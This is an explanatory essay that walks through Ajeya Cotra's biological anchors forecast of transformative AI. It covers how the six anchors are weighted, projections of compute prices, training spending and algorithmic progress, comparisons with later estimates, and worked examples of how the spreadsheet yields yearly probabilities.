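Suppose there are only two hypotheses, each with a 50% chance of being right. One puts the requirement between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP, with a median of 10²⁹, and the other puts it between 10³⁸ and 10⁴⁰, with a median of 10³⁹. Averaging the medians in orders of magnitude gives a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP, which both hypotheses rule out. Judged by that average, a developer with 10³¹ FLOP would seem certain to fail and one with 10³⁵ FLOP certain to succeed, but each would have a 50% chance of having enough.

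The same thing happens with the six anchors. Without the placeholder, their weighted average in orders of magnitude is about 3.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The table compares this with a simplified mixture in which each anchor's requirement is exactly its median.

| Computation available (FLOP) | Chance that it is enough, simplified mixture | Enough according to the average? |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 5% | No |
| 10³² | 25% | No |
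| 10³⁴ | 35% | No |
| 10³⁶ | 65% | Yes |
| 10³⁹ | 80% | Yes |
| 10⁴² | 90% | Yes |

In the real mixture, the probability rises smoothly because the anchors' distributions are wide and overlap.

Cotra treats the six anchors as competing hypotheses about what training requires. Averaging them would make sense if they were imprecise measurements of the same quantity, with errors that tended to cancel out. In the forum discussion *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, one commenter suspected that Roodman, the reviewer, objected to giving probabilities to conflicting models of the world, and found that objection odd. Forecasters still combine estimates by giving each one a weight. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which describes changes to the AI Futures Model, uses a weighted mixture of forecasts from several methods.

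*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls Cotra's combination a weighted average and says that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the model's estimates. That is plausible for the median, since the average of the anchors is very close to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, but it doesn't hold for the early part of the forecast. In the simplified mixture, 10³² FLOP has a 25% chance of being enough, all of it from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. With only the medium-horizon anchor, the chance would be zero. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors therefore have the most influence on the near-term probabilities that mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

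## Projecting compute prices and spending

To turn the combined distribution into dates, Cotra estimates how many FLOP the best-funded developer could buy for a single training run in each year $t$ from 2025 to 2100. The spreadsheet multiplies the FLOP that a dollar buys, $C_t$, by the dollars available for one run, $D_t$.

Both projections have a starting value, a growth rate and a limit. The template uses these values, with all money in 2020 dollars.

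| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2 years |
| Maximum spending on one run | 1% of frontier GDP |
| Growth of frontier GDP | 3% a year |

Spending here means only the computation for the final training run. It leaves out salaries, data and the smaller experiments that come first.

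Cotra put much less work into these numbers than into the training requirement. She had not read the semiconductor industry's technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. She considered her price forecasts more likely than any of her other estimates to be "knowably mistaken", meaning someone with the right expertise could already have corrected them. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote her comments on this from Part 4 in a comparison of her inputs with those of tournament forecasters.

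### What a dollar buys in 2025

Cotra started from the rental price of the V100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) that many developers were using to train AI in 2020. Renting one cost about $1 an hour. Lennart Heim explains in *Transformative AI and Compute* that a rental price is a convenient measure because it covers the hardware, the electricity and the cloud company's profit.

Chips run well below their advertised peak speed during training, partly because they have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. By Heim's account, Cotra assumes that developers get about a third of the peak. The V100's peak is about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so an hour's rental buys

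$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 3600 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is close to the 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that DeepMind got for AlphaStar and to the 10¹⁷ that Part 3 uses as an optimistic price for 2020. If the price halves every 2.5 years, 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 becomes 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, which is exactly the template's value. The 2025 figure therefore appears to be the 2020 price carried forward at the rate used for later years.

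By 2022, Cotra thought her starting price was too pessimistic. The V100 was already being phased out in 2020, and its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to get perhaps half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections raise the FLOP per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14. Hadshar lists Cotra's revised figure for 2025 as 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly ten times the original. At the rate the model assumes, prices would take about eight years to fall that far.

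### How fast prices fall

The halving time of 2.5 years is a compromise between a long period of fast progress and a more recent slowdown. The research group AI Impacts had collected much of the price data available at the time. Its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, or doubled every 1.2 years. More recently, the cheapest hardware had been taking 10 to 16 years for a tenfold improvement. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* found similarly slow progress for GPUs, whose prices were falling by around 17% a year, or halving in a little under four years.

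In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett quotes Cotra's reasons for choosing an intermediate rate. She thought the slowdown from 2008 to 2018 was probably more informative than older data and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change in the underlying technology, so she didn't want to extrapolate from ten slow years to a period several times as long. A technical adviser had also told her that the improvement from the V100 to the A100 fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

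Barnett found these arguments weak, especially the one about the A100. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power and so could run faster without overheating. Nothing had replaced it, and he expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or to fall even more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware projections were too optimistic.

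His objection matters most for the middle of the century. With a halving time of 3.5 years, a dollar would buy about one-seventh as much computation in 2050 as Cotra projects. By 2100 the difference would almost disappear, because even at that rate FLOP per dollar would reach the template's limit of 10²⁴ in about 2099. Barnett argues that the model projects huge amounts of computation late in the century mainly because it assumes fast price progress. A slower trend would change that result much only if prices took longer than 3.5 years to halve or the limit were lower.

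Later data favour Cotra's estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the FLOP/s a dollar buys had doubled every 2.46 years across its whole dataset, and every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine learning researchers use. Epoch AI later estimated that the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling roughly every 21 months, compared with the 30 months Cotra assumed. A commenter on Barnett's post had already suggested that the price of computation could fall faster for large AI runs than in general. Specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic all help AI training more than they help most other uses.

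Another commenter raised a longer-term problem, which is that further falls in compute prices may depend on building ever more expensive chip factories. The cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, much faster than the world economy grows. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC spent $17 billion on one that opened in 2020. If that trend continued, a factory would cost about $3 trillion by 2050 and as much as the whole world produces in a year by around 2080, so the trend has to stop before then. A third commenter replied that newer factories also produce far more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. Manufacturers might therefore be able to continue with smaller factories, though the commenter who raised the problem thought they would lose a lot of efficiency.

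### Where the improvements would come from

Cotra also estimated how much cheaper computation could get through improvements foreseeable in 2020. Heim summarises these improvements as a 144-fold gain over roughly 20 years.

| Source of improvement | Gain in FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 times |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 times |
| Manufacturers spread research costs over more years of sales | 2 times |
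| Buyers use each chip for longer before replacing it | 2 times |
| Larger scale, more specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 times |

The sixfold gain from chip design has two parts. Moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost, and Cotra thought designs with more localised memory could cut total costs by a factor of about three. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could provide another factor of two.

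Some of the other gains would come only if technical progress slowed. When new chips are barely better than old ones, manufacturers can sell the same design for longer and buyers have less reason to replace the chips they own. Heim concludes that the cost of computation would keep falling for a while even if chips stopped improving.

A 144-fold gain in 20 years means the price of compute halves about every 2.8 years, slightly slower than in Cotra's projection. That gain would raise the 2020 figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Cotra's projection passes that level in about 2038 and then rises by another factor of 70,000, to 10²⁴. She relied on improvements that nobody had yet identified and on new kinds of hardware for those later gains. She thought optical computing was the most likely of these, followed by three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing.

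Cotra said she was fairly confident in her price forecast until about 2040 and much less confident after that. Her median date for affordable training is 2052, so it depends on more than a decade of price falls for which she had no specific explanation. The main support for them is historical. Heim notes that she expects prices to fall by six orders of magnitude by 2100, only half as many as in the 60 years before 2020.

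### Reaching $1 billion by 2025

Cotra guessed that some company had already spent more than AlphaStar's $1 million, perhaps $2 million to $8 million, on an unpublished training run, such as one for a language model behind Google Translate. She forecasts when a developer will finish a run of a given size, which could be well before anyone outside the company hears about it.

Going from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025 takes ten doublings, or one every six months. Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace of growth and with what companies such as Google could afford. She expected enough excitement about deep learning that several companies would spend a few hundred million dollars on individual training runs based on promising research results, before the models earned much money.

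Spending could not double every six months for long, because another four years at that pace would take it from $1 billion in 2025 to $256 billion in 2029, about 1% of the US economy. The spreadsheet has only one doubling time for spending, so it cannot represent both a rapid increase up to 2025 and slower growth afterwards. This is probably why the projection starts in 2025, with the rapid increase already included in the starting value. The later start also leaves time for the years of design work that the 2020 training requirement allows.

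The $1 billion forecast turned out to be somewhat high. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates, puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that growth continued.

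Cotra's forecast was more accurate for the amount of computation. Her inputs imply a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that developers may have used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest models they trained in 2024. She expected developers to spend more and get less computation per dollar than they did, so the two errors partly cancelled out. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her annual growth rates for spending and FLOP per dollar with later data and judges both to be pretty close.

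### From $1 billion to $100 billion

To project spending after 2025, Cotra asked how much a company could raise if it saw a real chance of training a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A few executives at any of these companies could in theory have committed tens of billions of dollars to one project.

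Cotra thought one of the largest technology companies might also be able to borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project like this. These companies were each worth close to $1 trillion, about ten times their cash, so borrowing would add $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected them to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project by about 2040.

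Only part of that money would pay for the final training run. Cotra guessed that the full cost of a large project, including staff, data and smaller experiments, could fall to between two and ten times the cost of the run. That leaves about $100 billion for the run in 2040.

Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes about 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Part 4 rounds this to about two years, and the template uses 2. However, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute list Cotra's original input as 2.5 years in their comparison. It is uncertain which value Cotra entered in her best-guess sheet. Part 4 supports 2, but Cotra reviewed the comparison before publication and its other original inputs match hers, which supports 2.5.

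The choice of doubling time makes a moderate difference to projected spending for a couple of decades. In 2040, spending on the largest training run would be about $180 billion if it doubles every 2 years and $64 billion if it doubles every 2.5 years. By 2050, spending would have reached its cap in either case.

### The cap on spending

Cotra based the cap on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, or about 0.3% of GDP a year. The Apollo programme cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four most expensive years, or about 0.9% a year.

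Heim explains that Cotra went slightly higher, to 1% of GDP a year for up to five years, because she expected transformative AI to be worth more economically and strategically than either project. The whole effort would then cost 5% of a year's GDP. If the full cost is five times that of the final run, the run costs 1% of a year's GDP, the value in the template.

The cap is more generous than the comparison with megaprojects might suggest. Relative to the size of the economy, one training run at the cap would cost more than half as much as the entire Manhattan Project. The project around it would cost about three times as much as the Manhattan Project and 1.4 times as much as Apollo's peak years. Both were government programmes with a national rival in mind, and a private company would need either similar government support or an unusually large share of the economy's wealth. One percent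 is therefore easier to defend as an upper limit than as a prediction of what someone will spend. Cotra uses it mainly as a limit, but her projection reaches it quickly and stays there for the rest of the century.

### When the limits take effect

If both limits are hard, so that growth continues at a constant rate until it suddenly stops, the two projections are

$$C_t = \min\left(4 \times 10^{17} \times 2^{(t-2025)/2.5},\; 10^{24}\right)$$

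$$D_t = \min\left(10^{9} \times 2^{(t-2025)/2},\; 0.01 \times Y_{2025} \times 1.03^{\,t-2025}\right)$$

where $Y_{2025}$ is frontier GDP in 2025. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and five years of 3% growth would bring it to $24 trillion. With those numbers, spending reaches the cap in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion. FLOP per dollar has to double a little over 21 times to reach 10²⁴, which takes until about 2078.

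| Year | FLOP per dollar | Spending on one run | Affordable FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² |
| 2060 | 7 × 10²¹ | $680 billion | 4 × 10³³ |
| 2080 | 10²⁴ | $1.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁶ |
| 2100 | 10²⁴ | $2.2 trillion | 2 × 10³⁶ |

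Until 2042, affordable computation grows by about 87% a year, with rising spending contributing slightly more than falling prices. Once spending reaches the cap, growth drops to 36% a year, nearly all of it from falling prices. After 2078, affordable computation grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. Even in 2100, a developer can't afford the median requirement of the long-horizon or evolution anchor without more efficient algorithms.

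The spreadsheet probably approaches its limits more gradually than this. Heim describes its projections as logistic curves, which grow at a steady rate at first and then level off. The template also labels the 2-year figure as the doubling time "at start of period", which suggests that the doubling time gets longer later. A gradual approach also fits Part 4 better. With a logistic curve for spending, a 2-year doubling time gives about $120 billion in 2040, closer to Cotra's $100 billion than the $180 billion in the table.

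The difference between a logistic curve and a hard limit depends on whether FLOP per dollar or its logarithm follows the curve. If FLOP per dollar does, prices fall at nearly the full rate until the 2070s, and a dollar always buys at least half as much compute as it would with a hard limit. This fits Barnett's description, in which prices halve every 2.5 years for the next 50 years and then level off. If the logarithm follows the curve, progress slows much earlier. For example, if prices are halving every 2.5 years in 2025 and the decline slows from then on, a hard limit would give about 1.6 times as much compute per dollar in 2050 and about 20 times as much in 2075. Heim and Barnett don't give the formula in their descriptions, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Up to the middle of the century, the choice of shape changes projected prices by less than a factor of two.

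## Projecting algorithmic progress

Developers can afford more computation each year, and better architectures and training methods reduce the amount they need. Cotra models this reduction by lowering each anchor's 2020 training requirement by a constant percentage each year, up to a limit. She spent less time on this projection than on the 2020 requirement, compute prices or spending.

### Halving times and limits

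Each anchor has a halving time, $h_i$, and a maximum total improvement, $m_i$, in orders of magnitude. If progress continues at a constant rate and then stops suddenly at the limit, the gain in efficiency by year $t$ is

$$G_{i,t} = \min\left(2^{(t-2025)/h_i},\; 10^{m_i}\right)$$

Dividing the 2020 requirement by this gain lowers the whole distribution by the same factor and leaves its spread unchanged.

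Cotra gives the halving times, the limits, and the medians at the start and end of the forecast in Part 4. The yearly gains and the dates in the last column follow from her figures.

| Anchor | Halving time | Gain per year | Maximum gain | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median at the limit (FLOP) | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.22 times | 100 times | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
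| Short-horizon neural network | 3 years | 1.26 times | 100 times | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 2045 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.26 times | 1,000 times | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2055 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2 years | 1.41 times | 1,000 times | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 2045 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2 years | 1.41 times | 10,000 times | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ | 2052 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.41 times | 100,000 times | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 2058 |

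The short-horizon medians differ by a factor of only about 30, although the limit is 100, possibly because Cotra rounded the starting median.

Cotra describes the limits as levels the requirement reaches by 2100. If the requirement levels off gradually as it approaches them, as her price and spending projections probably do, it falls more slowly than the dates in the table suggest.

Algorithmic improvement starts in 2025, so the full 2020 requirement still applies in that year. Users who expect earlier progress can enter a separate adjustment for each anchor, which the template sets to zero. The template also sets every maximum gain to zero, so the forecast includes no algorithmic improvement after 2025 until users enter their own limits.

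### Two examples

The genome anchor's requirement halves every three years. Between 2025 and 2050 it halves 8.3 times, so the median falls by a factor of about 320, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10³³ to about 10³¹ FLOP. The reduction reaches its limit of three orders of magnitude around 2055, and the median stays at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP for the rest of the century.

The medium-horizon anchor has the same limit but a halving time of two years, so it reaches the limit about ten years earlier. Its median is about 10³³ FLOP in 2035 and 3 × 10³¹ from 2045 onwards. The 2050 median would be about three times higher with a three-year halving time and about six times lower with no limit, so by then the limit affects this anchor more than a one-year change in the halving time.

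### Why expensive anchors improve more

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's reason for giving each anchor its own values for algorithmic progress. If training a transformative model already takes very little computation, as the lifetime anchor implies, researchers have less waste to remove and further progress should be harder. The evolution anchor assumes a method about as inefficient as natural selection, which leaves much more room for improvement.

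This brings the anchors closer together. Their medians span 13 orders of magnitude in 2020 but only 10 once they have all reached their limits. The order stays the same, so the evolution anchor still requires the most compute.

The reasoning supports the direction of the differences but not the specific limits. At its limit, the lifetime anchor still requires about 100 times as much computation as a human brain performs by age 32, and the long-horizon anchor requires about ten billion times as much. Developers may never match a child's efficiency, but the brain's example gives no reason for progress to stop at these levels.

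Cotra also allows for breakthroughs that would make training feasible even if all six anchors are too low. The spreadsheet represents these by reducing the 10% weight assigned to the possibility that none of the anchors works. In one completed copy that uses Cotra's weights for the anchors, that weight falls to 3% by 2100, which raises the six anchors' combined share from 90% to 97%.

### The study behind the halving times

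Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The two OpenAI researchers measured how much the computation needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks, had fallen.

Hernandez and Brown took existing open-source versions of later classifiers and trained each one until it matched AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. Matching it meant including the correct label among the model's top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They calculated each model's training FLOP by multiplying the computation per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it.

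EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and each pass took half as much computation. GoogLeNet used about 2.6 times as much computation per pass as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes, so it needed 4.3 times less computation overall. Across all the models, the computation needed halved about every 16 months. By comparison, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

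The measured gain depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often made later models look two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy, with little effect on their final performance.

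Hernandez and Brown also compared models on other tasks.

| Task | Reduction in computation | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification at AlexNet's level | 44 times | 7 years | 16 months |
| Image classification at the level of ResNet-50, a stronger model | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
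| Dota | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |

The Go and Dota results each come mainly from one research group over a short period, so they are poor evidence of a long-term trend. The translation result covers three years of work by many researchers. It suggests that progress could be much faster on language than on image classification, but Cotra based her estimate on the image results, which covered a longer period.

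The same paper includes a much longer record from mathematical optimisation. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a fixed set of problems on the same hardware halved every 13 months. The chief executive of a company that sold such software designed the benchmark, and he had an incentive to show rapid progress.

Cotra's only other source was Grace's 2013 study of algorithmic progress in six domains, including chess and Go. She didn't examine it closely because most of the progress it covers predates the deep learning boom. Paul Christiano, who knew the results, told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

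### Why Cotra chose a slower rate

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed to train a transformative model every 24 to 42 months, compared with every 16 months for image classification. She expected slower progress for three reasons, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes from Part 4 of her report.

Algorithmic progress may be slower for a transformative model than for image classification and optimisation. Those are narrow problems with simple benchmarks, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the score. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers can't measure how much computation a new method would save in training one. They would have to improve image or language models and hope that the gains carry over. Halving the computation for a transformative model might also take separate advances in vision, language and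 motor control.

Cotra didn't use a formula for the adjustment, but Hadshar estimated its size. If the unadjusted halving times were about 14 to 21 months, multiplying them by 1.7 would give 24 to 36 months. That range covers every anchor except the lifetime anchor, which has a longer halving time. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to find a faster rate more reasonable.

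Hernandez and Brown give a reason for adjusting in that direction. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out all the progress that made AlexNet possible. Matching AlexNet by scaling up earlier image classifiers might have taken far more computation than AlexNet used. They also suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo used. They thought new capabilities might represent a further gain of 100 times or more that their main figure leaves out.

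This matters for Cotra's forecast because a transformative model would have new capabilities. The forecast depends on how quickly the compute needed to train one falls before anyone has done so, and the AlexNet measurement leaves out that period. Her reasons for a slower rate could still be right, since researchers can't optimise directly for a task they can't yet attempt. But the evidence available in 2020 didn't show which effect was larger.

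### Later estimates

Later research has mostly found faster progress than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* uses an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) that efficiency in computer vision grew about 2.5 times a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 6 times. As in Cotra's forecast, the rate for transformative models can differ from the computer vision rate, but users set that adjustment separately.

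Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, also expected faster progress on image classification. Their median forecast in a 2022 tournament implied a halving time of 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. Hadshar notes that their forecasts were usually more conservative than Cotra's, but here they were more aggressive. The comparison is loose because they were forecasting progress on ImageNet, while Cotra was forecasting progress towards a transformative model.

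Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of capability fell about threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls their estimate the standard one and says it covers pre-training, the main phase of training, from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

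The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI, made its own estimate using models from 2023 to 2025. The estimate includes post-training, the training that developers do after pre-training. MIRI fitted a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation, and found that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

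This may be too high for several reasons. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on particular benchmarks, and benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which replaces some training computation with computation at run time. Whether that counts as algorithmic progress depends partly on how the term is defined, but it reduces the training requirement without reducing the system's total computation by the same amount.

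*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar direct comparison by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. Estimates of the yearly reduction in computation ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because there were so few data points. Converting short-term gains to yearly rates can also produce absurd numbers. For example, a fivefold gain between two models released a month apart would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

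| Estimate | Gain per year | Equivalent halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classification | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, computer vision | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, language model pre-training | 3 times | 8 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10 times (range 2 to 400) | 4 months |
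| MIRI, including post-training | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

### What the estimates measure

Most of these estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls, which MIRI calls catch-up progress. Developers who are catching up know that the result is possible and can often copy published methods, so the compute needed may fall faster than it does for a capability that no model has reached. On the other hand, a benchmark can become so old that researchers stop trying to reach it with less compute. One forecasting team quoted by Hadshar noticed that nobody seemed to have submitted a result to the leaderboard OpenAI set up for training efficiency on ImageNet.

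The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on how much computation goes into training a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with LSTMs, an older type of network. It found that for models trained with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from hardware under Moore's law. The 2024 estimate it examined was a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or a factor of about 2.7 each year. Much of the difference comes from methods whose advantage grows with scale.

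That gives some support to Cotra's decision to allow larger gains for anchors that require more compute. However, her anchors require between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and nobody has tested how algorithmic gains behave in most of that range.

The same study found that a few large changes produced most of the gains. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured progress, counted in orders of magnitude, came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Most of the rest came from the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues identified in 2022. Transformers existed by 2020, so Cotra's starting requirement includes their benefits. Projecting the same average rate from 2025 assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements of similar importance.

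*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that algorithmic progress was Cotra's most damaging error. It compares her forecast's gain of about 1.3 times a year with Epoch AI's figure of 3 times, and argues that AlexNet's performance was an easy target for which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. Later evidence favours a faster rate than Cotra's for language models. It is less clear how much of that progress carries over to a transformative model, and nobody can measure that directly until one is trained.

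A faster rate would also make Cotra's limits much more important. If the requirement fell threefold each year from 2025, the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would reach their limits in about 2029, the genome and medium-horizon anchors in 2031, and even the evolution anchor in 2035. Someone who changed only the halving times in the spreadsheet would therefore get at most about ten years of rapid progress, then none for the rest of the century. To project rapid progress for longer, they would have to raise the limits too.

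## Turning affordable compute into a probability for each year

For each year from 2025 to 2100, the spreadsheet calculates the share of the requirement distribution that lies at or below the amount of compute a developer could afford. That share is the probability that training a transformative model has become affordable by that year.

### The layout of the spreadsheet

One tab contains the six distributions imported from the notebook, with their low values already cut. Users enter their assumptions in a separate tab, where the first rows cover compute prices, spending and economic growth, and apply to all six anchors. The other rows cover the training requirement.

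| Input | Template's starting value | Value for Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the requirement is larger than all six anchors, in 2025 | 0% | 10% |
| The same probability in 2100 | 0% | 3% in one completed copy |
| Shift in each anchor's requirement by 2025, in orders of magnitude | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of each anchor, from lifetime to evolution | 1 for each | 0.05, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 |
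| Halving time of each requirement, in years | 2 for each | 3.5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 |
| Maximum algorithmic gain, in orders of magnitude | 0 for each | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 |

The shift moves a whole distribution up or down without changing its shape. Someone who thinks algorithms became ten times more efficient between 2020 and 2025 would enter −1 for every anchor.

The same row lets users change an assumption from the notebook without rerunning it. Suppose a user thinks each synapse does ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed. The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors would need about ten times as much training compute, so the user would enter 1 for them. The three neural network anchors would need nearly 100 times as much, so the user would enter about 2 for those.

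The weights assume that at least one anchor is right, and they don't have to add up to 1. The spreadsheet divides each weight by the total, then multiplies the result by the probability that at least one anchor is right, which Cotra puts at 90%. Her six weights add up to 0.9, so the medium-horizon anchor, with a weight of 0.3, gets 0.3 ÷ 0.9 × 90%, or 30%.

The two rows for requirements larger than all six anchors let the probability of such requirements fall over time. In the completed copy, it falls by seven percentage points, and the anchors gain those points in proportion to their weights. The medium-horizon anchor, for example, rises from 30% to about 32% by 2100. Most of the effect comes late in the century. If the probability falls linearly, it is still nearly 8% in 2050.

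The template's starting values for the anchors are placeholders and don't represent Cotra's views. The template weights the anchors equally, at about 17% each. That is more than three times Cotra's weight for the lifetime anchor and a little over half her weight for the medium-horizon anchor. Leaving the first two rows at zero means assuming that one of the anchors must be right. The halving times of two years have no effect while the maximum gains are zero.

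### The calculation for one year

Algorithmic gains differ between the anchors, so each anchor has its own figure for effective compute in a given year. The spreadsheet finds the share of each anchor's distribution below that figure, and adding up the six shares by weight gives the forecast for the year:

$$P_t = (1 - u_t) \sum_i v_i \, P\left(R_i \le D_t \times C_t \times G_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $u_t$ is the probability that the requirement is larger than all six anchors, and $v_i$ is anchor $i$'s weight divided by the sum of the weights. As before, $R_i$ is the 2020 requirement, $D_t$ the dollars available, $C_t$ the FLOP each dollar buys, and $G_{i,t}$ the algorithmic gain.

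Each year's probability is cumulative because affordable compute never falls in this model, so a requirement that a developer can meet in 2040 is still affordable in 2041. To get the probability that training first becomes affordable in a particular year, a user subtracts the previous year's probability from that year's.

### Worked examples for 2030, 2050 and 2100

If prices fall, spending grows and algorithms improve, each at a constant rate until it reaches its limit, a developer can buy about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030, 2 × 10³² in 2050 and 2 × 10³⁶ in 2100. The table shows these amounts multiplied by the algorithmic gain for each anchor.

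| Anchor | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Effective compute in 2030 | Effective compute in 2050 | Effective compute in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10³⁴ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
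| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10⁴¹ |

In 2030, effective compute is above the median for only the lifetime anchor. By 2050 it is above the medians for the four anchors that require the least compute, and by 2100 it is above all six medians.

If every requirement were equal to its median, the forecast would be 5% in 2030, 65% in 2050 and 90% in 2100. The actual distributions are wide, so an anchor adds some probability well before effective compute reaches the anchor's median and doesn't add its full weight until long afterwards.

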